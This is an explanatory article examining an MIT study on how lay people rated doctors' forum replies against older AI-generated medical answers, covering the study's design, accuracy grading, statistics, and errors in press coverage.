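# How doctors' and AI medical answers were rated in the MIT "overtrust" study

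## What the study was and when it was reported

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how people without medical training judge AI answers to medical questions. Researchers have mostly evaluated such answers by asking doctors whether they are correct. For this study, the researchers recruited 300 members of the public online and showed them short answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest generated by a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to questions). "Overtrust" here means trusting an answer more than its accuracy warrants.

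Shruthi Shekar and Pat Pataranutaporn, who contributed equally, did the work at the MIT Media Lab with Pattie Maes, a professor there. Their co-authors were Chethan Sarabu, a physician at Stanford, and Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research.

### The design

The five researchers first released their study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), as a preprint, a version made public before journal publication. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that experts rated a chatbot's answers to questions on an online forum as better and more empathetic than physicians' answers. Because only experts had done the rating, Shekar and colleagues turned to the public. They wanted to know how well lay people can tell a doctor's answer from an AI answer, how they rate the two for validity, trustworthiness and satisfaction,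 and how knowing the source affects those ratings.

The researchers took 150 questions and the doctors' answers to them from HealthTap, a telemedicine platform where subscribers post questions to registered physicians. The questions included one from a parent about a three-month-old's cough and one from a football player about taping his fingers. A language model answered the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. The researchers then selected 90 question-and-answer pairs. Thirty had a doctor's answer, 30 a high-accuracy AI answer and 30 a low-accuracy AI answer. Each lay participant read ten pairs picked at random from the 90.

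In Experiment 1, participants guessed whether a doctor or an "AI text generator" had written each answer and said how confident they were. In Experiment 2, a new group was not told who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid (yes or no), how trustworthy and complete it was, and what they would do next if they were the patient. In Experiment 3, a third group answered the same questions, but each participant first saw a label attributing the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned these labels at random, regardless of who had written the answers, so participants in the "AI" group also read doctors' answers under that label.

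In the fourth part, three of the four physicians who had graded the AI answers, knowing they were from AI, then also graded the doctors' answers. Six other physicians graded both kinds without knowing which was which. Shekar and colleagues call this part preliminary, and it is much smaller than the other three.

### From submission to headlines

The researchers submitted the paper in June 2023 and posted the preprint in August 2024. The journal *NEJM AI* accepted the paper in October 2024 and published it on May 13, 2025, almost two years after it was submitted. The journal's identifier for the paper, AIoa2300015, appears to include the year of submission.

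In the preprint's abstract, low-accuracy AI answers "performed very similar to Doctors' responses, if not more". The published abstract, on the MIT Media Lab's project page for *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, has the same claim of similarity without "if not more". The narrower wording fits the data better, since the researchers reported that the low-accuracy answers' lead over the doctors' was not statistically significant.

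The technology press covered the study in August 2025, when *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* reported that people are likely to trust a bot more than a doctor even when the bot's advice is of low quality. In October, Hedrih (2025) summarized the study more carefully in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reporting that participants preferred the high-accuracy AI answers and rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. O'Donnell also seems to refer to the study in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, which says that Pataranutaporn had researched how people use AI for medical advice and found that they generally overtrust it. If so, the description is loose, because nobody in the study used an AI system; the lay participants read answers that the researchers had prepared.

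In January 2026 the study was in the news again, cited as proof that people trust AI over doctors. NewsBytes, an Indian news site, reported it alongside accounts of patients who were harmed after following a chatbot's advice. VICE ran the same cases, which suggests that both sites drew on a common report. In one case, a Moroccan man with a genital wart asked ChatGPT about the growth, read that it might be a hemorrhoid, and tried to tie it off with thread. These patients had no connection to the MIT study, which did not follow patients or record injuries.

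The January coverage also named the wrong journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study appeared in *NEJM AI*, a separate journal that the same publisher launched in 2024 for research on AI in medicine. The August 2025 article had made the same mistake and also wrongly gave June as the month of publication. Hedrih named the correct journal, and DHInsights (2025), a digital health site, gave the correct journal and month.

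The "AI" in the study was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT (released in November 2022) and the current rivals a reader in 2026 would probably have in mind. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge the model's age and argue that their findings about lay readers should carry over to newer systems, because those also produce fluent falsehoods. That is a reasonable expectation about how people read, but the researchers did not test it, and the study cannot show how often a present-day model is wrong.

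All 300 participants were lay people, and the ten physicians were a separate group, but some reports counted doctors among the 300. The published abstract may have contributed to this mistake, because it gives the figure of 300 and states that "both experts and nonexperts exhibited bias" without saying how many physicians took part. That statement probably also led to the press claim that experts preferred AI. DHInsights wrongly reported that 300 people had reviewed the advice without knowing its source. A third of them had been told a source, true or false, and another third were asked to guess it. Only the participants in Experiment 2, fewer than a hundred people, rated the answers for trust with no source given.

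### The lay participants

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to be at least 18 and fluent in English, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women. They recruited 100 people for each of the three experiments. After removing those who did not finish or who failed the screening questions and attention check, they analyzed 98, 96 and 100 participants, 294 in all.

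| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 98 | 96 | 100 | 294 |
| Aged 18–24 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 53 |
| Aged 25–34 | 31 | 41 | 38 | 110 |
| Aged 35–49 | 37 | 26 | 24 | 87 |
| Aged 50–64 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 36 |
| Aged 65 or over | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Women | 49 | 45 | 49 | 143 |
| Men | 43 | 48 | 47 | 138 |
| Bachelor's degree | 41 | 39 | 36 | 116 |
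| White | 76 | 63 | 73 | 212 |

About 85 percent of the participants were between 18 and 49. Only eight of the 294 were 65 or over, and only one of them was in Experiment 2, which supplies the main ratings of trust. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about older people, who tend to have the most medical questions and face the greatest risk from a bad answer. Shekar and colleagues note the narrow age range and add that an online panel may lean towards people who are comfortable with technology. They also point out that the participants were role-playing. None of them had asked the question or had the condition, so they lacked a real patient's worry and background knowledge.

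The three groups also differed somewhat, with people under 35 making up 48 percent of the first and 59 percent of the second and third. Such differences matter little within an experiment, because everyone reads a random mix of answers. But they are a reason for caution when comparing experiments, such as the unlabeled ratings of Experiment 2 with the labeled ones of Experiment 3.

### Blinding, rating scales and statistical tests

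In a blinded rating, people judge an answer without being told who or what wrote it. Blinding matters here because the reputations of doctors and AI can affect how people read their answers. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people found health advice from human nurses more credible than advice from AI, although the content of the advice often mattered more than its source. If raters see answers labeled "doctor" and "AI" and score the doctor's higher, the doctor may have written the better answer, or the label may have raised the score. Without labels, a difference in scores can only come from the text of the answers.

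Blinding limits what Experiment 2 can show, which headlines about the study tend to overlook. Participants did not know whether any particular answer came from AI, whereas people who consult a chatbot know that it is one. A high rating therefore shows that participants approved of the written answer, but not that they would trust AI over a doctor if they had to choose. Experiment 3 comes closer to testing that because its participants had a source in mind, though not always the right one.

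Most of the ratings use a Likert scale, on which people mark their agreement with a statement, such as "The given response is trustworthy", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers usually average such marks, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. For the yes-or-no question about validity, the study's researchers counted yes as 1 and no as 0, so an average of 0.87 means that 87 percent of the ratings were yes.

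Plain averages can mislead when the same people rate several answers. Suppose two raters have no preference between doctors and AI, but a generous one gives every answer a 5 and a stricter one gives every answer a 4. If the generous rater happens to get seven AI answers and three doctors' answers, and the stricter rater gets three AI answers and seven doctors' answers, the AI answers average 4.7 and the doctors' answers 4.3. This 0.4 gap comes entirely from chance, and it is about as large as the differences in trust that the study reports.

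To deal with this, Shekar and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that allows for the same person rating several answers and the same answer being rated by several people. In outline, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for that type of answer + the rater's leaning + that particular answer's leaning + chance

In the example, the model would attribute the gap to the two raters' leanings and show no difference between doctors and AI. The term for the particular answer similarly adjusts for answers that happen to be unusually good or bad. This term was needed because each answer had only about 8 to 12 ratings and each type had only 30 answers.

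The results come with p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. For example, a fair coin tossed ten times will land on the same side nine or ten times in about 2 percent of attempts, so nine heads out of ten gives a p-value of about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. In Experiments 1 and 2, Shekar and colleagues first tested whether the three types of answer differed on a given question, and compared them in pairs only if they did. Three comparisons at the 0.05 level carry a roughly 14 percent risk of at least one false alarm if they are independent, so the researchers adjusted the p-values for the pairs upwards. The adjustment covers only the three comparisons within a question and doesn't account for participants in Experiments 2 and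 3 answering eight questions about each answer.

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two things are equal. Getting eight heads in ten coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.11, but that doesn't prove the coin is fair, because ten tosses are too few to tell. Similarly, most of the headlines were based on a comparison that found "no significant difference" between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers, but there could still be a modest difference in either direction.

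## How the answers were written and graded for accuracy

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap's public forum, 25 in each of six medical domains: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnostics and tests, procedures and surgeries, medications and treatments, and recovery and wellness. Each question has one doctor's posted reply and one answer from text-davinci-002, for 300 answers in all.

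The researchers ran the model on its default settings, with a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a set of candidates. The temperature sets how strongly the draw favors the likelier candidates. The software raises each candidate's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 88 and 12 percent, while a temperature close to 0 makes the first candidate almost certain. At 0.7, enough was left to chance that a second run on the same question could have given a noticeably different answer. The 256-token maximum is roughly 190 English words, far more than the model usually used.

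### One question and its two answers

The preprint includes several questions with both answers. In one, a HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. This condition is air in the tissue under the skin, most often on the chest or neck, according to *Subcutaneous emphysema*, a page in the US government's MedlinePlus health encyclopedia. The user seems to have confused it with emphysema, a chronic lung disease. Surgeons treat severe emphysema with lung volume reduction surgery, removing diseased lung tissue so that the healthier tissue works better, according to WashU Medicine.

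The doctor's reply begins with "No" and explains that subcutaneous emphysema usually results from a collapsed lung, that the treatment is a tube between the ribs to drain the air, and that the condition can take days to clear even after the lung has expanded again. It ends by noting that lung volume reduction surgery is elective and not a treatment for an acute problem. MedlinePlus supports the main points, although it also lists other causes, such as a tear in the windpipe or esophagus, and mentions the chest tube only for patients whose lung has collapsed.

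The AI answer is a single sentence, to the effect that the surgery "may improve subcutaneous emphysema, but this is not guaranteed". The surgery does not treat this condition and can cause it, though the hedge makes the answer sound careful. In *Twenty four-month follow-up after bullectomy, unilateral and bilateral lung volume reduction surgery*, a review of patients at one hospital, 10 of the 39 people who had lung volume reduction surgery developed subcutaneous emphysema as a complication.

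A lay reader would have trouble spotting the mistake because the AI answer is fluent, modest in tone and consistent with the question's premise, while the doctor's reply contradicts that premise and uses the abbreviation "Subcut." Neither answer includes the important advice from MedlinePlus that people should call emergency services at once if they feel air under the skin, particularly after an injury.

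### How the physicians graded the AI answers

To sort the AI answers, Shekar and colleagues recruited four general physicians from Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, and paid them with a $100 Amazon gift card. The physicians knew that AI had generated the answers, which may have affected their ratings. Each worked through a spreadsheet of the 150 questions, rating each question's difficulty and then scoring the answer for accuracy, strength and completeness.

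To rate accuracy, the physicians marked "yes" if all the information in the answer was accurate and up to date, "maybe" if the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, and "no" if any of it was inaccurate. Strength meant how definite the advice was, so an inaccurate answer could still score high on strength. Completeness meant how thoroughly the answer dealt with the question.

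The researchers included the extra scales partly to keep other judgments from affecting the accuracy marks. A physician might hesitate to call an answer accurate if it names one correct treatment but omits several others. With a separate scale for completeness, the physician could mark the answer accurate but incomplete. However, the researchers grouped answers by their accuracy marks alone, so a high-accuracy AI answer could still have left out something a patient needed to know.

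The researchers counted each yes as 3, each maybe as 2 and each no as 1, then added the four marks for a total between 4 and 12. Answers scoring 10 or more went into the high-accuracy group, and the rest went into the low-accuracy group. The preprint also describes high-accuracy answers as having at most two maybes and no noes, and low-accuracy answers as having a majority of marks at "maybe" or worse. These descriptions mostly, but not always, match the groups based on total scores.

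| Marks from the four physicians | Sum | Group by score | Group by the rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 12 | high | high |
| yes, yes, yes, maybe | 11 | high | high |
| yes, yes, maybe, maybe | 10 | high | high |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 10 | high | neither |
| yes, maybe, maybe, maybe | 9 | low | low |
| yes, yes, maybe, no | 9 | low | neither |
| maybe, maybe, maybe, maybe | 8 | low | low |
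| yes, yes, no, no | 8 | low | neither |
| no, no, no, no | 4 | low | low |

An answer with three yeses and a no is the hardest to classify. Its score of 10 puts it in the high-accuracy group, although one of the four physicians found inaccurate information in it. Under the rule in words, it fits neither group, because the single no rules out high accuracy and one mark of "maybe" or worse is too few for low accuracy. The researchers placed all 150 answers in one group or the other, which suggests that they sorted by the score. If so, some answers in the high-accuracy group may contain an error that only one of the four physicians caught.

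The sums also don't show how much the physicians agreed. A score of 8 can mean that all four thought the answer depended on the patient's situation, or that two thought it entirely accurate and two thought it wrong. In the second case, the score reflects the physicians' disagreement as much as the quality of the answer.

Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that four graders is a small number, but they do not consider it a critical problem because they reduced the scores to two categories. That argument works for answers with very high or very low scores. It is weaker near the cutoff, because an answer with two yeses and two maybes moves from the high-accuracy group to the low-accuracy group if one physician changes a yes to a maybe.

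The preprint does not give the marks for the answer about lung surgery. A physician applying the definitions strictly would probably mark it "no", since it offers the wrong operation as a possible treatment, while a more lenient one might mark it "maybe" because it is hedged. Four noes would give it a score of 4, two noes and two maybes 6, and four maybes 8. All three scores fall in the low-accuracy group, so readers could not tell from that label alone whether the physicians thought the answer wrong or merely debatable.

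### What "low accuracy" covers

By this method, 56 percent of the AI answers were high accuracy and 44 percent were low accuracy, or 84 and 66 answers.

The lay participants saw only 30 of the 66 low-accuracy answers. Scores in that group can range from 4 (four noes) to 9 (for instance, a yes and three maybes), so how inaccurate the 30 were depends on which ones the researchers picked. Shekar and colleagues say they used the physicians' ratings to select the answers, but they don't explain how they chose within each group.

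The label "low accuracy" can therefore suggest something worse than the physicians found, and many readers of the headlines will have pictured plainly false advice. An answer with four maybes is in the low-accuracy group even though no physician found anything false in it, only information that was debatable or depended on the patient. A lay person who rates such an answer as trustworthy is not obviously making a mistake.

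The physicians also did not rate how much harm an answer could do, although the preprint's abstract refers to participants' readiness to follow "potentially harmful medical advice". Some of the low-accuracy answers may well have been dangerous, and the one about lung surgery could mislead a patient with a serious condition. But the accuracy score is not a measure of harm, since some inaccurate answers are harmless and an accurate answer can be dangerous because of what it omits.

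### Unsorted doctors' replies and unmatched questions

The researchers sorted the AI answers by accuracy before showing them to the public, but they did not sort the doctors' replies. The 30 doctors' replies in the lay experiments presumably include some excellent and some weak ones. This affects both main comparisons.

Participants preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' replies, but those answers were the better 56 percent of the model's output, while the doctors' replies were unscreened. If the researchers had also removed the weaker 44 percent of the doctors' replies, the rest might have scored higher. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors' replies, which shows that they cannot tell bad advice from good only if the doctors' replies were good. Three of the physicians graded the doctors' replies, but only after the lay experiments had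 used the unsorted set.

The second problem is that the study generated only one AI answer per question. Each answer was either high or low accuracy, so the two groups of AI answers respond to entirely different questions. If the model did well on simple questions and badly on complicated ones, the high-accuracy answers would be about simpler problems. Participants might trust an answer about a baby's cough more than one about heart medication, whatever the quality of the answers. A difference in ratings between the two groups could therefore come from the answers, the questions or both.

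The mixed-effects model does not solve this, because it cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of difficulty if the harder questions also got the less accurate answers. The physicians had rated each question as easy, medium or difficult, according to whether a general physician would need to look something up or consult a colleague. These ratings could have helped, but Shekar and colleagues did not report them.

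The researchers could have used a stronger design by running each question several times at a temperature of 0.7 and looking for questions that received both an accurate and an inaccurate answer. Participants would then have read accurate and inaccurate answers to the same questions, with the doctors' replies to those questions as a third group.

### Length, sentiment and readability

People might prefer one type of answer because it is longer, friendlier or easier to read, so the researchers compared the three types by computer. They found no statistically significant differences.

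| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 0.154 |
| Average sentiment score | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.107 |
| Average reading ease | 24.6 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 0.250 |

All three types of answer were short, at around three sentences or fewer, and the AI answers varied more in length than the doctors' did. The doctors wrote slightly more on average, so greater average length cannot explain the participants' preference for the high-accuracy AI answers. Length could otherwise have been a factor, because language models have a reputation for long answers and raters may reward length.

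The sentiment scores come from VADER, a program designed for social media posts that rates the emotional charge of a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The averages are all close to zero. Reading ease is the Flesch score, a standard formula in which a higher number means an easier text:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The AI answer about lung surgery is one sentence of 16 words and 32 syllables, or two syllables per word. Its score is 206.8 − 16.2 − 169.2, or about 21, which is usually taken to mean a text for university graduates. Most people would find the sentence easy to follow apart from the name of the condition. Medical terms have many syllables, and a few of them can lower the score of such a short text whether or not the writing is clear.

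These checks also seem to cover the full pool of 300 answers, not the 90 selected from it for participants to read. The sentiment test gives the reported p-value of 0.107 with groups of 150, 84 and 66 answers, but about 0.45 with three groups of 30. The averages for the 90 answers may have been different.

A larger problem is that word counts and formulas miss much of what makes a text seem trustworthy. The answers printed in the paper differ in obvious ways, although Shekar and colleagues argue that the checks control for confounding linguistic factors. One user asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. The doctor's reply opens with "2 difficulties with: this question" and corrects the user's description of how a pacemaker works. The AI answer notes that research is limited and suggests talking to a healthcare provider. Many readers would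 find the doctor's tone brusque, but a sentiment score would hardly reflect that.

The doctors' and AI answers also differ in structure. A user who had a brain injury four years earlier asked how to diagnose a possible nerve condition behind their headaches. Much of the doctor's reply copies the question, and it then advises seeing a primary care doctor or a pediatric neurologist. The AI answer describes the usual steps of taking a medical history, doing a physical examination and running tests such as scans. Some of the awkwardness in the doctors' replies comes from the website, where replies often start with a few words and a colon, such as "Basics:" or "Tape is usually:". The researchers kept these openings, which look odd away from the site.

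The doctors' replies also contain spelling mistakes. The reply about taping a football player's fingers has "iif", "circulaiton" and an unclosed parenthesis. Such errors likely lowered trust in the doctors' answers. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, report a randomized experiment in which misspellings and words in capital letters both reduced lay readers' trust in online health information. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* reports that when healthy volunteers read short statements about multiple sclerosis, their trust fell by nearly the same amount with each additional error. The volunteers knew little about the disease, which is probably why they used spelling as a clue.

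The lay participants in the MIT study likewise read short medical texts on subjects that most of them could not judge. The researchers did not count or correct spelling errors before the experiments, so participants may have preferred the AI answers partly because they had fewer of these errors. That would still be an advantage for AI in everyday use, but it would not be evidence that people find AI's medical judgment more convincing than a doctor's.

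### Forum replies as a stand-in for doctors' advice

Hedrih raised a more basic objection in his report on the study. Doctors tend to post on forums like HealthTap voluntarily, and they probably aim to be useful rather than give the best or most thorough answer they can. A comparison with doctors who were trying their hardest might produce different results.

HealthTap's descriptions of its service support him. In *How do I ask an anonymous question?*, HealthTap invites people to submit general health questions for free and says a doctor will typically reply within a day. It asks them not to seek a diagnosis or treatment plan on the forum and recommends a video visit for that. HealthTap intends the answers only as information, not as a conversation between a patient and a doctor. Several questions in the study, including those about the headaches and the marijuana, would break these rules,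 although the rules may be newer than the questions.

The format also limited what doctors could write. In InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, an account of the site's early days, chief executive Ron Gutman said that replies could be no longer than 400 characters, so patients had to visit a physician to find out more. He described the service as education, not medical practice. The doctor's reply about lung surgery is almost exactly 400 characters long, which may explain the abbreviation. The limit cannot have applied to every reply in the study, because the one about taping fingers is well over it. But doctors still had limited space years later. A forum reply in HealthTap's *cluster of spots* (2019) includes a request for more background so that doctors can give a focused answer "in the limited space available", and one in HealthTap's *how does this work* (2019) distinguishes the forum's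 "brief informational answers" from paid private consultations.

Doctors have reasons to answer carefully. They answer for free, as InformationWeek's *HealthTap Lets You Ask The Doctor* notes, but a good reply can improve a doctor's reputation and bring in local patients. CBS News reported that HealthTap screens its physicians, and other doctors on the site can show whether they agree with a reply. The AI answers were also limited, because the model could not ask the user questions and had no medical record to consult.

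How the researchers chose among replies is less clear. HealthTap's *Lung surgery*, a page of related questions, shows that two doctors answered the one about subcutaneous emphysema and six weighed in. The study used one of those answers, but the researchers do not explain in the preprint how they picked it. The choice may not have come up often, since 23 of the 30 questions on that page have only one doctor's answer. Still, a HealthTap user who saw two answers and several doctors' reactions would have had more information than a study participant, who saw only one answer.

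The researchers chose HealthTap because they wanted real questions from the public and replies from registered physicians. It was a sensible source for that purpose, and many people get medical information this way. The replies are a fair sample of what a person might receive from a free question-and-answer site, but they are a poor substitute for a consultation. Shekar and colleagues point out that in a consultation a doctor would usually ask for more context before giving advice. A doctor who was asked the lung surgery question in a clinic would probably first have found out which kind of emphysema the patient had.

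## How lay participants rated answers without knowing the source

Most of the headlines about trust come from Experiment 2, which was blinded. Shekar and colleagues analyzed ratings from 96 people, who each read ten random question-and-answer pairs and responded to eight items about each pair. This produced about 960 sets of ratings, or roughly 320 for each type of answer.

### The eight items

The questionnaire is in the preprint's supplement.

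| Subject | Wording | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | "I understand this health question" | 1 to 5 |
| Understanding the answer | "I understand the response to this health question" | 1 to 5 |
| Validity | "Is this a valid response?" | yes or no |
| Trustworthiness | "The given response is trustworthy" | 1 to 5 |
| Completeness | "The given response is complete and satisfactory" | 1 to 5 |
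| Searching further | "After receiving this response, would you need to search for additional info?" | 1 to 5 |
| Following the advice | "After receiving this response, would you follow the advice given in this response?" | 1 to 5 |
| Seeking care | "After receiving this response, would you seek medical attention?" | 1 to 5 |

The last three items each opened with the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." They were phrased as questions, such as "would you seek medical attention?", but the scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which fits a question poorly. Most people probably took a 5 to mean "definitely".

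The questionnaire had no item on whether an answer was accurate. The validity item comes closest, but "valid" can mean true, reasonable or relevant to the question. The questionnaire didn't define validity for lay participants, although the physicians had a written definition of accuracy. A participant could reasonably have called the AI answer about lung surgery valid because it addressed the question and contained no promises.

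The completeness item has a different problem. It is a double-barreled question, meaning that it combines two questions but allows only one answer. A reader who found an answer thorough but rude, or short but adequate, had to give it a single score. The physicians rated completeness on a separate scale, so their completeness scores and the lay participants' do not measure the same thing. The item also put the doctors at a disadvantage if, as Hedrih suggested, they had written their forum replies to be useful rather than thorough.

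In the published abstract, Shekar and colleagues write that both experts and nonexperts found the AI answers "more thorough and accurate" than the doctors'. But no item measured accuracy for the nonexperts, and the claim about thoroughness depends on the item that mixed completeness with satisfaction. The abstract also refers to a "preference" for AI answers. This was a difference in average ratings, since participants read one answer at a time and never chose between a doctor's and an AI's.

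### The ratings

The table gives the average rating for each type of answer, followed in parentheses by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. The p-value is for the overall test of whether the three types differed.

| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | 3.98 (1.35) | 4.07 (1.21) | 3.87 (1.34) | 0.43 |
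| Understanding the answer | 3.97 (1.21) | 4.58 (0.73) | 4.48 (0.87) | 0.000008 |
| Validity (share of "yes") | 0.81 (0.39) | 0.95 (0.22) | 0.87 (0.34) | 0.011 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 (1.13) | 4.26 (0.86) | 4.06 (1.06) | 0.0058 |
| Completeness | 3.55 (1.33) | 4.03 (1.11) | 3.77 (1.30) | 0.005 |

Participants rated every type of answer fairly well. The doctors' replies scored lowest on all four items about the answer, but their average trustworthiness rating was still close to "agree," and participants judged them valid in four out of five ratings.

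To judge how large the gaps are, it helps to compare them with the spread of the ratings. A common measure is Cohen's d, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, define as the difference between two averages divided by the average of their standard deviations. For trust in high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies, this gives:

d = (4.26 − 3.85) / ((0.86 + 1.13) / 2) = 0.41 / 0.995 ≈ 0.41

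Brysbaert and Stevens put a typical effect in psychology at a d of 0.4, which they describe as small. For comparison, the difference in height between men and women has a d of 2.3. The next table gives the same calculation for the other gaps and the p-values Shekar and colleagues reported for each pair.

| | High-accuracy AI minus doctors | Low-accuracy AI minus doctors | High-accuracy AI minus low-accuracy AI |
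|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the answer | 0.61 (d = 0.63, p < 0.0001) | 0.51 (d = 0.49, p < 0.0001) | 0.10 (d = 0.13, p = 0.394) |
| Validity | 0.14 (d = 0.46, p = 0.011) | 0.06 (d = 0.16, p = 0.277) | 0.08 (d = 0.29, p = 0.124) |
| Trustworthiness | 0.41 (d = 0.41, p = 0.005) | 0.21 (d = 0.19, p = 0.156) | 0.20 (d = 0.21, p = 0.156) |
| Completeness | 0.48 (d = 0.39, p = 0.004) | 0.22 (d = 0.17, p = 0.181) | 0.26 (d = 0.22, p = 0.181) |

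A trust gap of 0.41 points is equivalent to 41 of every 100 ratings moving up one step on the scale. That is noticeable on average, but it is a poor guide to any single rating. The type of answer accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in trust ratings, by a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations. Consistent differences between raters and between individual answers account for about 40 percent, based on the intraclass correlation that Shekar and colleagues report.

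Participants rated the validity of each answer with a yes or no. They judged 19 percent of the doctors' replies invalid, compared with 13 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5 percent of the high-accuracy ones.

The advantage of the high-accuracy AI answers over the doctors' replies is fairly secure statistically. Extending the researchers' adjustment to all eight items raises the overall p-values for trust and completeness to about 0.035, which is still significant, and the p-value for validity to about 0.055, which is just above the threshold for significance. The advantage is harder to interpret, because the high-accuracy answers were the model's better ones and the researchers had not screened the doctors' replies in the same way.

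The largest gap is in how well participants thought they had understood the answer. This is also the only item on which the low-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than the doctors' replies. The separate group in Experiment 1 rated the same item and also found the AI answers easier to understand. Their average ratings were 4.53 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.56 for the low-accuracy ones and 4.32 for the doctors' replies. There was no significant difference between the three types on a reading-ease formula, which evidently doesn't measure everything that readers noticed. For example, the doctor's reply about headaches begins with "PCPNeurologist:", which runs the abbreviation for primary care physician into the next word.

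Clearer writing may explain part of the gap in trust, because people are unlikely to rate an answer highly if they cannot follow it. Shekar and colleagues did not report whether the gap was smaller among answers that participants understood equally well. The item also measures only whether participants felt they understood an answer. A person could strongly agree that they understood the one-sentence answer about lung surgery and still have a false idea of what the operation does.

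### Did participants trust the answers too much?

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* starts from the problem that people often fail to rely on automated systems appropriately. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) defines the terms in their model. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what a system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If resolution is low, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust.

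A high average rating is therefore not enough to show overtrust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, likewise argues that trust should be judged by how well it matches actual capability, not by how high it is. An average of 4.06 for the 30 low-accuracy AI answers would be too high if all of them were dangerously wrong, but about right if most were merely debatable.

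Experiment 2 offers better evidence on resolution. Average trust was 0.20 points lower for the low-accuracy AI answers than for the high-accuracy ones, and the share of "yes" replies on validity was 87 percent, compared with 95 percent. The physicians must have seen a larger difference. Under the scoring rule, a high-accuracy answer needed a "yes" on accuracy from at least two of the four physicians, and a low-accuracy answer could have at most two, because a third would have raised its score to 10. So at most half of the physicians' accuracy marks for the low-accuracy answers were "yes", compared with 87 percent of the lay validity ratings.

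Shekar and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it is probably the best support in their data for the word "overtrust". The comparison is loose because only the physicians could mark "maybe". A physician who marked an answer "maybe" on accuracy might well have called it a valid response if forced to choose, and an answer with four maybes could then have scored 100 percent. Without the physicians' marks for the 30 answers, we can't tell what share of "yes" replies would have been right.

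It is unclear whether participants noticed that the low-accuracy AI answers were worse than the high-accuracy ones. On average, they rated the high-accuracy answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete, and said they were more inclined to follow them and less inclined to look for more information. These differences would be expected if participants noticed some of the faults, but none was statistically significant.

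This pattern calls for caution for two reasons. First, the same people rated the same answers on every item, and someone who trusts an answer will tend to call it valid and complete as well, so similar results across items are not independent evidence. Second, the two groups of AI answers responded to different questions. Participants reported understanding the questions behind the high-accuracy answers slightly better (4.07 against 3.87). That difference was not significant either, but it fits the possibility that the model did better on simpler questions.

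The averages could also mean either that participants rated all the low-accuracy answers slightly lower or that they recognized a few as bad and were misled by the rest. Ratings of the low-accuracy answers were more spread out than ratings of the high-accuracy ones, which would fit the second possibility, but only the average rating for each of the 30 answers could show which is right.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

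Shekar and colleagues write in their abstract that low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies "performed very similarly", but they had found only that the differences in validity, trustworthiness and completeness were not statistically significant.

This mistake is very common. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimate that between 76 and 85 percent of articles discussing a nonsignificant finding treated it as showing no effect. Their count includes softer wording, such as a statement that two groups were similar, because it gives readers the same impression.

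Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains the problem with an invented study of red deer. A biologist compares the heart rates of stags when walking and when rutting, having decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute is too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245 in both versions of the study. In one version, the data also rule out a difference of 10 beats or more in either direction, so the biologist can conclude that there is no meaningful difference. In the other, a difference of more than 10 beats is still possible, and the biologist has to collect more data. The biologist cannot tell from the p-value alone which situation applies.

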